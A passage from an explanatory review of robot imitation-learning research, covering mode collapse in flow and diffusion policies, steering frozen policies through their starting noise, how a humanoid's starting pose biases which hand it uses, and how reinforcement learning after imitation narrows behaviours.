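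Keeping more ways lowered the score on five of the seven tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the drop in the four-way tasks to the recovered ways, which the policy performed less reliably. In the QR-code task, the recovered way succeeded 40% of the time and the others between 58% and 88%. The matching may also contribute, because it ignores the observation. If demonstrators always go right in some situation, training for that situation will mostly use noise that lies nearer to rightward actions, but the robot may draw any noise when it acts.

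### Adding noise only where demonstrators diverge

A robot does not need alternatives at every moment. Jia and colleagues use the example of a simulated agent that can take four routes to its goal. It has a choice at a junction, but not in the narrow passage that follows. Their policy, MARS, therefore varies the amount of starting noise:

starting point = (1 − w) · recent actions + w · noise

A small additional network sets w between 0 and 1 for each component of the action. Suppose the robot's recent action was 0.1 and the noise is either +1 or −1. With w = 0.05, the starting point is 0.145 or 0.045, so the noise makes little difference. With w = 0.9, the starting point is 0.91 or −0.89, and these two values can lead to opposite routes.

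Without another loss term, training would push w towards zero, because a robot's next actions usually resemble its recent ones more than they resemble noise. Jia and colleagues add a term to counteract this. For each moment in the demonstrations, they find the 20 moments with the most similar recent actions and measure how much the next actions differ. The added term penalises the network if its starting points vary less than those next actions do.

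This method compares recent actions but not camera images. If two demonstrators made the same movements and then reached in different directions because the cup was in different places, the method would count that as variety, even though the image determines the right action. The policy would then use more noise than necessary.

In the four-route task, Jia and colleagues trained an ordinary flow policy on 200 demonstrations and ran it 100 times. It took the four routes 20, 24, 29 and 24 times, so standard training does not always lose modes. When they added a loss that penalised error in the final action, the counts changed to 10, 36, 40 and 4. A policy that started from recent actions without noise kept to one route and often got stuck near an obstacle.

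MARS also succeeded more often than ordinary flow across four tasks on real robots, by 16.67% on average. Each task had equal numbers of demonstrations for two ways of doing it. MARS needed about 5 milliseconds to compute an action, instead of 28, because it takes fewer steps when w is small. In three of the four tasks, it also used the two ways slightly more evenly.

In one real-world task, the robot had to pick up a mug by its rim or its handle. Ordinary flow favoured one grip more when trained on 50 demonstrations instead of 200, or for 800 epochs instead of 400. MARS kept a balance of 0.8 in both cases, which corresponds to a six-to-four split if all ten trials succeed. With only ten trials per policy, these results are suggestive at best.

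Noise also helped in a simulated block-stacking task that offered no choice of strategy. After 100 epochs, MARS reached 98% success, compared with 86% for the policy without noise and 58% for an ordinary flow policy with a comparable network. Jia and colleagues think a little noise lets the policy account for small differences between demonstrations, which a deterministic policy has to treat as errors.

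### Where the disagreement comes from

Pan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues agree that in Push-T, a standard generative policy nearly always goes one way from a symmetric position. Pan's group attributes this to sparse data, while Zhang's group attributes it to the way training pairs actions with noise.

Sparse data and the random pairing of actions with noise both have support as explanations, but neither is complete. Zhang and colleagues' policies lost a direction that was present in every batch, which sparse data alone would not explain. Chew Chia and colleagues also paired actions and noise at random, but their policies kept all four ranges of action when the data contained them at the same observation, so random pairing doesn't always destroy modes. Training length also appears to matter, since variety declined during training in both studies and in the mug task. Nobody has yet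 varied data density, pairing and training length on one benchmark, which would show how much each contributes.

Differences between the benchmarks explain why ordinary flow looks better in some studies than in others. The four-route task has 200 demonstrations of an agent moving in two dimensions, so many of them pass close to the same junction. Observations from a robot with cameras can differ in far more ways, so its demonstrations are less likely to overlap like this.

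The definition of a mode explains less of the dispute over Push-T, because both groups tested a fixed symmetric situation, but it matters more in Kitchen. A regression policy can complete the Kitchen subtasks in many orders across different situations, but it would repeat the same order whenever it received exactly the same observations. An engineer who tests a policy only from varied starting positions could therefore miss a complete mode collapse, in which the policy loses the different ways of doing the task that the demonstrations contained. To detect it, the engineer has to repeat the same start with different noise.

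There is good evidence for Pan and colleagues' main claim that generative policies do not owe their success on these benchmarks to keeping several ways of doing a task. In Zhang and colleagues' own results, policies trained with random pairing showed less variety but scored at least as high on six of the seven tasks. But every demonstrated way remained possible in those tests, and an alternative would be most useful if something blocked the preferred way.

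Chew Chia and colleagues tested a different use for variety in a truck-unloading robot, which drew several candidate actions and used a simulator to pick the best before acting. The policy trained on ten plans per state succeeded more often and worked faster with ten candidates than the ordinary policy did with 100. Most of the ordinary policy's candidates were alike, so drawing more of them added few new options.

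## How the starting noise selects a behaviour

Because a flow policy's computation is deterministic once it has drawn its starting noise, the trained policy is a fixed function:

action = f(observation, starting noise)

In the corridor, starting noise below about −0.52 takes the robot to the left of the post, and higher noise takes it to the right. An engineer can therefore choose the side by setting the noise, without retraining the policy. The same is true of a diffusion policy with a deterministic sampling method such as DDIM. The older DDPM method adds fresh noise during sampling, so the starting noise influences the action but does not determine it.

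Most of these policies output a chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and the starting noise has one component for every number in the chunk. The large pretrained policy π0 outputs 50 actions of 32 numbers each, so its starting noise has 1,600 components.

### Regions of noise

Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, call the set of noise vectors that lead to one behaviour mode its noise zone. They prove that in an ideal flow policy, each zone receives the same share of random draws as its mode has in the learned behaviour. They also prove that around each noise vector there is a neighbourhood in which every other vector leads to the same mode. Its radius is at least

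e^(−Λ) · (distance from the resulting action to the boundary between modes)

where e^Λ is a bound on how much the flow can stretch the distance between two points.

This guarantee can be very weak. In the corridor, noise values of −0.53 and −0.51 are 0.02 apart, but they lead to actions of −1 and +1, which are 2 apart. Any bound on how much the flow stretches distances must therefore be at least 100. If the boundary between left and right is at 0, the action +1 is one unit from it, so the guaranteed radius is at most 0.01. The actual zone is much larger, because noise of +1 would have to fall by about 1.5 before the robot changed sides.

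A trained policy only approximates the ideal flow. Its errors matter most for starting noise near a boundary between modes, where a small error in the action can change which one the policy selects.

Ma and colleagues tested how well noise predicts behaviour in the simulated task with four routes to a goal. They ran an ordinary flow policy 1,000 times and recorded the noise used to generate the first chunk, keeping only the components for vertical movement. Among the 939 successful runs, the average noise rose with the height of the route, from −0.303 for the lowest to 0.286 for the highest. They then centred the random noise on each route's average in turn, without changing its spread, and ran the policy 100 times each time.

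| Centre of the noise | Lowest route | Second route | Third route | Highest route | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.303 (average for the lowest route) | 62 | 27 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.182 (average for the second) | 52 | 29 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.135 (average for the third) | 6 | 15 | 34 | 43 | 2 |
| 0.286 (average for the highest) | 3 | 8 | 29 | 56 | 4 |

With ordinary noise, 20% of successful runs took the lowest route. Moving the centre of the noise by less than a third of its standard deviation tripled that share. The middle routes were much harder to select. Noise centred on the second route's average led to the lowest route more often than to the second. The zones of the middle routes probably lie between those of their neighbours, so noise with the usual spread often falls outside them.

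Noise can select a mode only if the policy has kept more than one. For three of the ten Push-T policies that Zhang and colleagues trained with random pairing, all 256 noise vectors they tried led to actions closest to the same demonstrated sequence.

### Changing plans halfway

A robot usually carries out only the first part of a chunk, then observes the scene again and computes a new chunk from new noise. *SEAM* (2026) points out that two independent noise draws can lead to incompatible modes even when the observation has barely changed. Suppose the robot in the corridor makes five decisions before its position favours either side. The chance that all five choose the same side is 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or about 17%. In practice, the first movement often takes the robot to one side, where the demonstrators agree, so switching is more likely when the robot moves slowly or replans often.

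Engineers have mostly dealt with this by linking the actions in successive chunks. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes two earlier methods. One samples several chunks and rejects those that do not continue the previous one, and the other computes each new chunk to fit actions the robot is already certain to carry out. In *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry to the LeHome Challenge 2026, the policy pulls each new chunk towards the last actions of the old one. The pull acts only early in the computation, while the chunk is still mostly noise, and helps the robot stay in the mode it has begun.

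*Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) instead examines whether the noise for one decision should be related to the noise for the next. The simplest way to relate them is to use the same noise every time. A robot in the corridor that always uses noise of +1 will keep right as long as the boundary between the zones stays below +1.

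### Searching for a golden ticket

Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, found that a well-chosen constant noise vector often makes a policy more successful than fresh noise does. They call such a vector a golden ticket. The policy's weights stay frozen, and the simplest search has three steps:

1. Draw a number of noise vectors at random.
2. Run the policy with each vector from the same set of starting situations, using that vector for every decision.
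3. Keep the vector with the highest average reward and test it from new starting situations.

They also used the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of vectors, keeps the best few, moves the centre and spread of the next batch towards theirs, and repeats. Dropping poor vectors after a few trials makes this search more efficient.

In one of their simulated tasks, Patil and colleagues had a robot pass three levels of obstacles. The demonstrations covered two sets of routes. When they ran the policy with 300 constant noise vectors, the robot took a wide variety of routes, and a few vectors led to a route absent from the demonstrations. The policy could also take this route with ordinary random noise, so the search had found a behaviour that training had already produced by accident. After a random search, an engineer can score the recorded runs again for a different goal, such as taking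 that unusual route, without running more trials.

The best constant vector beat random noise in 46 of 51 combinations of task and policy. In three of the other five, the policy already succeeded every time with random noise. In the remaining two, the best vector found lowered the success rate, from 52.2% to 42.6% and from 62% to 60%.

Four of the 46 improvements were on real robot arms.

| Real-robot task | Success with random noise | Success with the best constant vector | Test trials | Vectors tried | Search trials |
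|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 80% | 98% | 50 | 6 | 150 |
| Assemble a piston | 60% | 88% | 25 | 22 | 61 |
| Pick up a banana | 50% | 68% | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Push a cup | 40% | 100% | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The average gain was 31 percentage points, though the largest gain was measured over only ten test trials. In the cube task, the researchers also found a noise vector with which the robot succeeded in only two of 50 trials. The same policy could therefore succeed or fail almost every time, depending only on its starting noise.

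The count of 46 shows that good vectors usually exist, but an engineer will not necessarily find one quickly. For some simulated tasks, the researchers tried 5,000 vectors, each in 100 starting situations. On seven tasks with the pretrained policy GR00T N1.5, the best vectors raised success by an average of 30 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the search three times for each task, the average gain was 20 points. On a task that involved putting a carrot on a plate, the three searches found vectors with success rates of 79%, 51% and 93%, compared with 72% for random noise.

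Patil and colleagues leave open why constant noise helps. It may keep the robot from changing plans halfway, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Constant noise usually did not help on a simulated task called Can, where only 2.5% of 200 random constant vectors beat fresh noise. A good vector may also select a more reliable behaviour. If the robot in the corridor succeeds 90% of the time on the left and 50% on the right, random noise gives 62% success overall, while constant noise from the left zone gives 90%.

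### Learning to choose the noise

A constant noise vector cannot be adjusted to what the robot sees. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduced DSRL, which trains a small network to choose the noise from the observation. The frozen policy then turns the noise into an action. Reinforcement learning treats the frozen policy as part of the environment, so the small network learns which noise earns reward in each situation. DSRL only has to supply noise and receive the resulting action, so it does not need access to the policy's weights.

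Several noise vectors can lead to almost the same action, especially where the demonstrators all did nearly the same thing. In the corridor, noise of 0.3 and noise of 1.7 both take the robot to the right. If the robot hits something after trying 0.3, it should not have to try 1.7 to learn that 1.7 is also a bad choice.

One version of DSRL uses this overlap by training two critics, networks that estimate future reward. The first learns the value of actions from the robot's experience. The second learns the value of noise. To train it, the algorithm draws random noise, passes it through the frozen policy, and copies the first critic's estimate for the resulting action. The robot can learn about many noise vectors this way from a single trial. On one simulated task, DSRL needed about half as many samples with this technique as without it. The technique also lets DSRL learn from old recordings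 that contain actions but no noise.

Wagenmaker and colleagues also tested DSRL on real robots. A policy trained on ten demonstrations put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 trials, and after about 40 practice episodes with DSRL it succeeded in 9 of 10. They also used DSRL to steer π0, which has 3.3 billion parameters. π0 turned on a toaster in 5 of 20 trials before DSRL and in 18 of 20 after 80 practice episodes. It put a spoon on a plate in 15 of 20 trials before DSRL and 19 of 20 after, a difference small enough to be chance.

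### The cost of each method

DSRL can adapt to the scene, but it has more settings to get right. In one of Patil and colleagues' tests, DSRL beat its published result with networks of two 64-unit layers and failed with two 512-unit layers. It also struggled to choose all 1,600 noise components for π0, but worked when it chose 32 components and repeated them for all 50 actions in the chunk, so the noise did not vary within the chunk. On three simulated tasks with π0, random search for a constant vector improved the policy about as efficiently as this restricted DSRL.

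Random search can work with so many components because its success depends on how common good vectors are. If 2.5% of vectors beat fresh noise, as on Can, ten draws have a 22% chance of including one, and 100 draws have a 92% chance. With π0 on one of the simulated tasks, more than half of 200 random vectors beat fresh noise, so ten draws would almost certainly include one. However, a few trials per vector may not be enough to identify a good one.

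In Patil and colleagues' tests, two million simulated steps on Can took 32 minutes of computing time with random search and 827 minutes with DSRL, because DSRL also has to train its networks. The saving would probably matter less on a real robot, where the trials take much of the time. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that well-tuned DSRL may perform better, since it can choose different noise for different situations.

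### Does one vector do the same thing everywhere?

A constant vector that has worked in one scene can make the robot behave differently in another. In the corridor example, suppose that 70% of the demonstrators in a second corridor pass on the left instead of the right. The boundary between the zones then moves from −0.52 to +0.52. With noise of +1 the robot still passes on the right, and with noise of −1 it still passes on the left, but with noise of 0 it now passes on the left instead of the right. The robot would change sides for the roughly 40% of random draws that lie between the two boundaries.

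Patil and colleagues tested vectors across tasks with the small pretrained policy SmolVLA. Each vector below was among the best for at least one of ten tasks. The table shows success rates on five of those tasks.

| Task | Random noise | One constant vector | Another constant vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 82% | 36% | 100% |
| T3 | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| T4 | 76% | 16% | 94% |
| T5 | 82% | 92% | 4% |
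| T9 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 92% | 80% | 59% |

The first constant vector did as well as random noise or better on seven of the ten tasks, but its average success rate was lower because it failed so often on the other three. One vector can work for several tasks if the search includes all of them. When the researchers searched for a single vector for both opening and closing a drawer, the best one raised GR00T's success rate from 84% to 97.3% at opening and from 65% to 98.3% at closing.

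Within a single task, a vector's effect seems more stable, since the best vectors kept working from new starting positions. But these tests measured only success, not whether the robot kept the same grip or route. A vector could lead to a left-hand grasp in one scene and a right-hand grasp in another and score equally well in both.

It is also unclear how often nearby vectors agree. Ma and colleagues prove that they lead to the same mode unless they are close to a boundary. Patil and colleagues stress that nearby vectors can lead to very different actions, which is one reason they search without gradients. Both can be true, since vectors close to a boundary can lead to different modes, as −0.53 and −0.51 do in the corridor. Small differences can also build up over an episode.

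The experiments do not show how common such abrupt changes are. The four-route test found a broad trend across the noise, but did not compare starting noises that were close together. Patil and colleagues also tried a search that estimates which direction in noise space improves the reward, and it failed on some seeds. Abrupt changes could explain these failures, but so could the difficulty of estimating a direction in so many dimensions from a few noisy trials.

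### What steering can reach

Steering by noise can only select actions the frozen policy can already produce. If every noise vector makes a policy start clockwise around the block from a given position in Push-T, neither a constant vector nor DSRL can make it start anticlockwise from there.

This limit applies to individual actions, so steering can still produce whole behaviours that the policy almost never completes by itself. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested DSRL on ten simulated tasks using only existing recordings. The original policy had a success rate of 0% on nine of them. DSRL raised the rate above zero on seven of those nine, in one case to 88%, and left it at 0% on the other two. In the task that reached 88%, the policy must have been able to produce useful actions at many points, even though random noise almost never combined them into a success.

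A policy also does not seem to need very varied training to be steerable. On Can, DSRL worked about equally well on policies trained for 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 epochs, although longer training might be expected to make them repeat the demonstrations more closely. DSRL was slower at first with data from inexperienced operators, but it soon caught up. Steering may therefore often improve small details, such as where the gripper closes, without switching to a different behaviour mode.

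Zhang, Sun and Xiu (2026), in *Beyond Noise Steering*, loosen the limit by also changing the computation inside the frozen policy. Their method, DLSRL, trains a small network to output the starting noise and a second vector. Another small network turns the second vector into a correction, which the method adds to the policy's hidden states (the numbers that its layers pass on) while the policy computes an action:

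new hidden state = hidden state + λ · correction

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. In the corridor, noise alone can select −1 or +1. A correction might then change +1 to 1.1 if the robot needs to steer slightly further from the post.

On Can, DLSRL reached about 99% success, compared with about 90% for DSRL. Without noise steering, the corrections alone raised success from about 27% to 52%. With λ at 0.09, the policy improved fastest at first but then fluctuated, while 0.06 gave the best balance of speed and stability. On six tasks with π0, DLSRL also shortened the average episode by 15% to 25% relative to DSRL, though some of this may come from fewer failed episodes. All these tests were in simulation. Unlike DSRL and constant-noise search, DLSRL needs access to the policy's hidden states.

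## How a humanoid's starting pose decides which hand it uses

A generative policy receives an observation along with the starting noise, and this observation usually includes the robot's pose. Jung and Park (2026) found in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* that a robot's starting pose can determine which hand it uses. Their simulated Unitree G1 humanoid had to pick up an apple from its left, its right or the centre, put it on a plate, let go and lift its arm. The robot could use either hand to succeed.

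They fine-tuned GR00T N1.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model. According to NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025), one part of the network encodes the images and the instruction, and a second part computes the actions from that encoding, the robot's state and random noise. The state consists mainly of joint readings, the angles measured by sensors in the joints.

### How the pose became a cue

The first set of 306 demonstrations used only two starting poses. The robot started from one pose when the apple was on the left or in the centre, and from the other when it was on the right or in the centre. Whenever the apple was off-centre, its side could therefore be predicted from the pose. In preliminary trials, for which Jung and Park give no figures, the policy tended to choose a hand based on the robot's starting pose rather than the apple's position.

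The two-weight policy from the discussion of gradient descent can show how this happens. Suppose that its first reading describes the pose (2 for the pose used with apples on the right, −2 for the other) and its second describes the apple's side in the image (1 for right, −1 for left). An action of 1 means the right hand and −1 the left. Every demonstration then requires 2a + b = 1, and training from zero ends at weights of 0.4 and 0.2. If the robot now starts in the left pose with the apple on the right, its action is

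0.4 · (−2) + 0.2 · 1 = −0.6

and it reaches with the left hand. If the demonstrations had paired each pose with both sides, only the weights 0 and 1 would fit them all, and the robot would follow the apple.

The example assumes that the pose gives the stronger signal. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that proprioception, a robot's sensing of its own body, often does give the stronger signal in real policies. When a gripper closes, for instance, one number changes from 1 to 0, while the camera image changes by only a few pixels. Relying on the number can reduce training error fastest, so the part of the network that processes images learns less.

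One experiment tested this by running a vision-only policy on a simulated assembly task and replacing its actions for ten time steps with those of a policy that also received the gripper's position, orientation and degree of opening. The replacement did little harm while the arm was continuing a movement, but it clearly lowered success when the arm most needed its cameras, to locate the part it was about to use.

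### A score for hand preference

Jung and Park measure the early preference for one hand with what they call the HandPriorScore:

score = (right activity − left activity) / (right activity + left activity)

To calculate activity, they divide the difference between each joint's commanded and current angles by how much that difference typically varies for that joint. They combine the results for the arm and hand on each side, ignoring the direction of movement, and average them over the first 120 time steps. If the right side has an activity of 3 and the left side 1, the score is +0.5. If the two activities were swapped, the score would be −0.5.

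They then split the average scores for the two target sides into two parts:

residual bias = (score for right targets + score for left targets) / 2

target responsiveness = (score for right targets − score for left targets) / 2

Here are three invented policies.

| Policy | Score, apple on right | Score, apple on left | Residual bias | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the apple | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
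| Follows it partly | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ignores it | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

The second policy does respond to the apple, but its right side is more active even when the apple is on the left.

A score near zero can mean that both sides are equally active or that neither moves much. Any commanded movement also counts as activity, so an arm that has to leave an awkward starting pose raises the score for its own side even if the other hand then picks up the apple. Counts of which hand tried to grasp the apple are easier to interpret.

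### Swapping two joint angles

One starting pose, which Jung and Park took from a single early demonstration with the apple on the right, produced a strong bias to the right and little response to the apple's position. They compared it with the average starting pose of all the early demonstrations with right-hand targets. The two poses looked broadly similar, but the same policy behaved very differently depending on which one it started from.

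The largest differences were in the fourth and sixth joints of the right arm, at 1.27 and 1.39 (about 73 and 80 degrees, if the figures are in radians). No other joint in that arm differed by more than 0.39. The researchers swapped the angles of the fourth and sixth joints between the poses and left the other joints unchanged. As a control, they swapped the angles of the first and seventh joints instead.

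| Starting pose | Right-arm joints swapped | Right-hand attempts with the apple on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Biased pose | None | 7 of 8 |
| Biased pose | Fourth | 3 of 10 |
| Biased pose | Fourth and sixth | 0 of 4 |
| Biased pose | First and seventh (control) | 9 of 9 |
| Average pose | None | 0 of 12 |
| Average pose | Fourth and sixth | 7 of 7 |
| Average pose | First and seventh (control) | 0 of 12 |

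The samples are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the trials were independent and the swap had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 7 of 8 against 0 of 4 would occur about 1% of the time, and the reverse swap gave an even clearer result. GR00T also generates its actions from random noise, but the counts are close to all or nothing, which suggests that the noise rarely changed which hand it used from these poses.

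The control is weaker evidence because its joints differed much less between the poses. It shows that not every change to two joints switches the hand, but any large change still might. The swap also moved the simulated arm, which changed the joint readings, the camera images and the distance from the hand to the apple. The experiment therefore shows that the arm's position caused the choice, but not which of these changes was responsible.

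Jung and Park repeated the test with two other policies and another pose, from which the robot sometimes reached with its left hand for an apple on the right. The two-joint swap was physically impossible in that pose, so they swapped four joints across both arms. Left-hand attempts fell from 11 of 13 to 1 of 9 with one policy and from 4 of 14 to 0 of 12 with the other, though the second difference could be chance. The reverse swap did not reliably create the bias in either policy, so the same joint angles don't have the same effect on every policy.

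### Covering a wrist camera

The policy in the two-joint experiment received images from a high camera and one camera on each wrist. When Jung and Park masked the right wrist camera at the biased pose, the robot tried its right hand in 40.5% of trials with the apple on the left, down from 97.1%. Masking the left wrist camera lowered the figure only to 88.2%. The image from the right wrist therefore strengthened the preference for the right hand but cannot fully explain it.

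A masked camera is also an unusual input that may never have appeared in the policy's training data, so Jung and Park treat the result as a measure of sensitivity, not as the share of the preference that comes from the camera.

The measured effect of the masks on the policy's commands depended heavily on whether the commands were expressed as absolute joint angles or relative to the current angles. GR00T N1.5 outputs absolute angles. Suppose two joints are at 1.0 and 0.5, and one command moves the first joint to 1.1 while another moves the second to 0.6. The target angles, (1.1, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.6), are nearly parallel, with a cosine distance of only 0.006 (0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle). After subtracting the current angles, the commands become (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and their distance is 1. In the experiment, the cosine distance between commands with and without the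 masks was 0.002 to 0.008 for absolute angles and 0.04 to 0.16 for relative ones. An engineer who compared only absolute angles could easily miss a change in the robot's next movement.

### Eight poses instead of two

To weaken the link between pose and side, Jung and Park collected a new dataset from eight starting poses that varied in arm height, wrist orientation and symmetry. They recorded 19 demonstrations from each pose with the apple on the left and 19 with it on the right, 304 in all. The average success rate across six test poses rose from 5.8% to 63.3% for a policy with only the high camera, and from 14.2% to 72.5% for one that also had wrist cameras. The new dataset was about the same size as the old one, so the amount of data cannot explain the improvement.

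However, the new data covered more poses and also paired each pose with both sides. Testing a dataset with two poses, each paired with both sides, would separate the two effects. The old success rates suggest that coverage mattered a great deal. A robot that merely chose its hand by its pose should still have succeeded in many trials, because either hand counted. A success rate of 5.8% means the robot was failing at much more than choosing a hand.

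Coverage also helped locally. The high-camera policy still succeeded only 30% of the time from one test pose. Adding demonstrations from two poses on either side of it raised the success rate to 75%.

Training on the eight poses did not remove the hand preference from every pose. The policy in the joint-swap experiment is one of those Jung and Park trained on the eight-pose data, but the biased pose was not among the eight. In the two-weight example, pairing each pose with both sides drives the weight on the pose to zero, which removes the preference for every pose. But a large network can learn to choose a hand based on the apple's position in eight poses and still be influenced by its own arm's position in a ninth.

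### When more data and more cameras fail to help

Jung and Park next mixed the simulated demonstrations with recordings from real G1 robots and tested each policy from 17 starting poses, with 20 trials per pose. All the policies in this table used only the high camera.

| Training data | Share from the simulated apple task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated apple task only | 100% | 61.5% |
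| Plus the apple task on a real robot | 45% | 62.9% |
| Plus seven real picking tasks | 9.4% | 40.3% |
| Plus 13 real tasks of various kinds | 4.6% | 32.6% |
| Seven real picking tasks, simulated data sampled more often | 45.5% | 61.5% |

The last row suggests that the seven extra tasks hurt performance mainly by reducing how often the simulated task was sampled. Sampling that task more often restored the average, and success from the eight training poses reached 74.4%, compared with 56.9% without any real data. From the biased pose, however, success stayed at 20%. Before the change, the robot often failed to settle on either hand; afterwards, it reached across with the wrong one in 58% of cases.

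A related problem affects large collections of robot data. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces misleading cues to collections made up of subsets that each have little variety but differ greatly from one another. If every task has its own narrow range of starting poses, adding tasks can give a policy more poses to use as cues.

Adding wrist cameras also had mixed effects. With the simulated data alone, they raised average success from 61.5% to 76.8%, but at the biased pose they lowered success from 85% to 60% and increased the residual bias from +0.12 to +0.25. When the training data included the real apple task, wrist cameras raised success at that pose from 30% to 70%. Jung and Park report one policy for each combination of data and cameras, so some of these differences may come from the training seed.

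### Joint readings as a shortcut

The hand study covers one task, one robot and one family of policies. Other studies show that sensitivity to the starting pose is common, although they measure success rather than the choice of hand. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the arm's starting pose in a simulated benchmark, and the success rate of the pretrained policy π0 fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. All ten models tested lost at least 44 percentage points.

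Newer models do better, but not uniformly. *ΔWAM* (2026) compiles results for the same benchmark, including 77.5% for π0.5 and 89.7% for X-VLA under changed starting poses. It also lists two figures for π0, 6.0% and 40.8%, the second from a rerun, so evaluation details matter a good deal. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 60.8% for changed starting poses and 94.9% for changed lighting, but warns that the two kinds of change may not be equally difficult.

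A lower score does not show whether the robot's readings of its own pose or the images caused the problem. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) separated these causes more cleanly than the joint swap did. They fine-tuned π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimetres high. At table heights of 72 and 90 centimetres, it failed all 30 trials. When they shifted only the height reading to compensate for the change in table height, it succeeded in all 30 trials at both heights. The images were not altered, so the height reading must have caused the failures.

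Removing the readings also worked in that task, provided the cameras showed enough. Without the readings, the policy succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at the lower table and 17 of 30 at the higher one. With two wide-angle cameras on the wrist, it succeeded in 30 and 29. The policy commanded movements relative to the hand's current position, so it didn't need to know the hand's absolute height.

In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested π0 on a task where a robot had to pick up a cup. They closed the gripper early, so that its readings resembled those of a successful grasp although it was empty. π0 carried on towards the goal without the cup in 46 of 50 trials. The same remedy, masking the readings, reduced this to 17 trials, but it also lowered the success rate in normal trials from 70% to 40%. The policy had trained with those readings, so masking them afterwards is a harsher test than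 training without them.

In a study with more tasks, the readings helped slightly. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, trained policies with and without them on 45 simulated kitchen tasks. Average success was 54.6% without the readings and 55.7% to 57.7% with them, depending on how the network received them. Only the largest gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. The readings can also provide information that the cameras miss. *ACiT* (2026) describes a policy that relies mainly on joint readings and backs off to retry after a failed grasp. Its developers attribute this behaviour to the reading of a fully closed, empty gripper.

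Changing how the readings describe the pose may be enough. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, tested this on a robot that moves along rails to set fallen bottles upright on shop shelves. A policy that received its absolute position on the rails succeeded in 5% of trials at familiar positions, and the researchers stopped testing it at new ones because its movements were dangerous. When they measured position from where each episode began, the success rate was 50% at familiar positions and 25% at new ones. Without any rail position, the success rate was 20% at both familiar and new positions.

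On the G1, subtracting the starting angles would remove the starting pose from the joint readings, but the cameras would still show where the arms were. Alvarez and colleagues applied the method only to the rails and left rotating joints to later work. GR00T N1.6, the successor to the model in the hand study, instead outputs movements relative to the current state for most robots, according to NVIDIA. This changes the policy's outputs but not its inputs, so the starting pose could still influence the choice of hand.

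### When is the other hand wrong?

Using the hand on the opposite side from the apple, which Jung and Park call the wrong hand, isn't always a mistake. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action for Policy Reasoning in Multi-Arm Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a two-armed system that chooses to grasp an object with the hand opposite the side where it will place it, because this shortens the whole movement and keeps the arms out of each other's way.

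If the right hand reaches across, picks up the apple and puts it on the plate, the choice of hand is task-equivalent, even if an irrelevant joint angle caused it. The choice is a failure if the hand can't reach the apple, drops it or hits the other arm, or if the instruction asks for the left hand.

The apple trials contain some of both. These are the results for four policies from the biased pose.

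| Policy | Reached across with the wrong hand | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, high camera | 6% | 85% |
| Simulated data, high and wrist cameras | 33% | 60% |
| Seven real tasks added, high camera | 0% | 20% |
| Same data, simulated task sampled more often | 58% | 20% |

The third policy failed by not committing to either hand. Among the first two policies and the last, those that crossed more often succeeded less often, which suggests that the wrong hand often failed. But masking the right wrist camera more than halved the wrong-hand attempts from this pose and left the success rate about the same. Either the robot often succeeded with the wrong hand, or the mask made it worse at some other part of the task. Separate success rates for each hand would distinguish between these explanations.

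## How reinforcement learning after imitation narrows the options

Imitation often leaves a robot with a policy that can do a task in several ways, but none reliably. Engineers then fine-tune the policy with reinforcement learning, continuing its training with a reward for success. This usually raises the success rate, but the policy can lose some of the ways that worked before.

Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. A policy that always gets past the post in the corridor earns the maximum reward whether it always goes left, always goes right or mixes the two in any proportion. Lochab, Li and Zhang prove this in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) for language models that solve problems with checkable answers, and the proof uses nothing specific to language. How often the policy goes each way therefore depends on the training updates, not on the reward alone.

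### Why the more common way grows

For the robot that learned from scratch to use either hand, the updates cancelled on average because both hands always succeeded. They no longer cancel if the policy sometimes fails. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the balance between two outcomes changes in an idealised form of training without sampling noise:

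rate of change of log(p₁ / p₂) = p₁ · A₁ − p₂ · A₂

Here p is the probability of an outcome and A is its advantage, the outcome's reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose the robot passes the post on the right in 30% of attempts, passes it on the left in 20% and hits it in 50%. Both successful outcomes have an advantage of 0.5, but the equation's first term is 0.15 for the right and 0.10 for the left, so the probability of passing on the right grows relative to that of passing on the left. As training continues, the equation gives these splits.

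| Attempts that fail | Successes on the right | Successes on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 10% | 69% | 31% |
| 1% | 83% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |

If the policy never fails and both ways earn the same reward, both advantages are zero and the average drift stops. In the example, the drift slows as failures become rare. "Inevitable", the word Sinha and colleagues use for this collapse, is therefore too strong.

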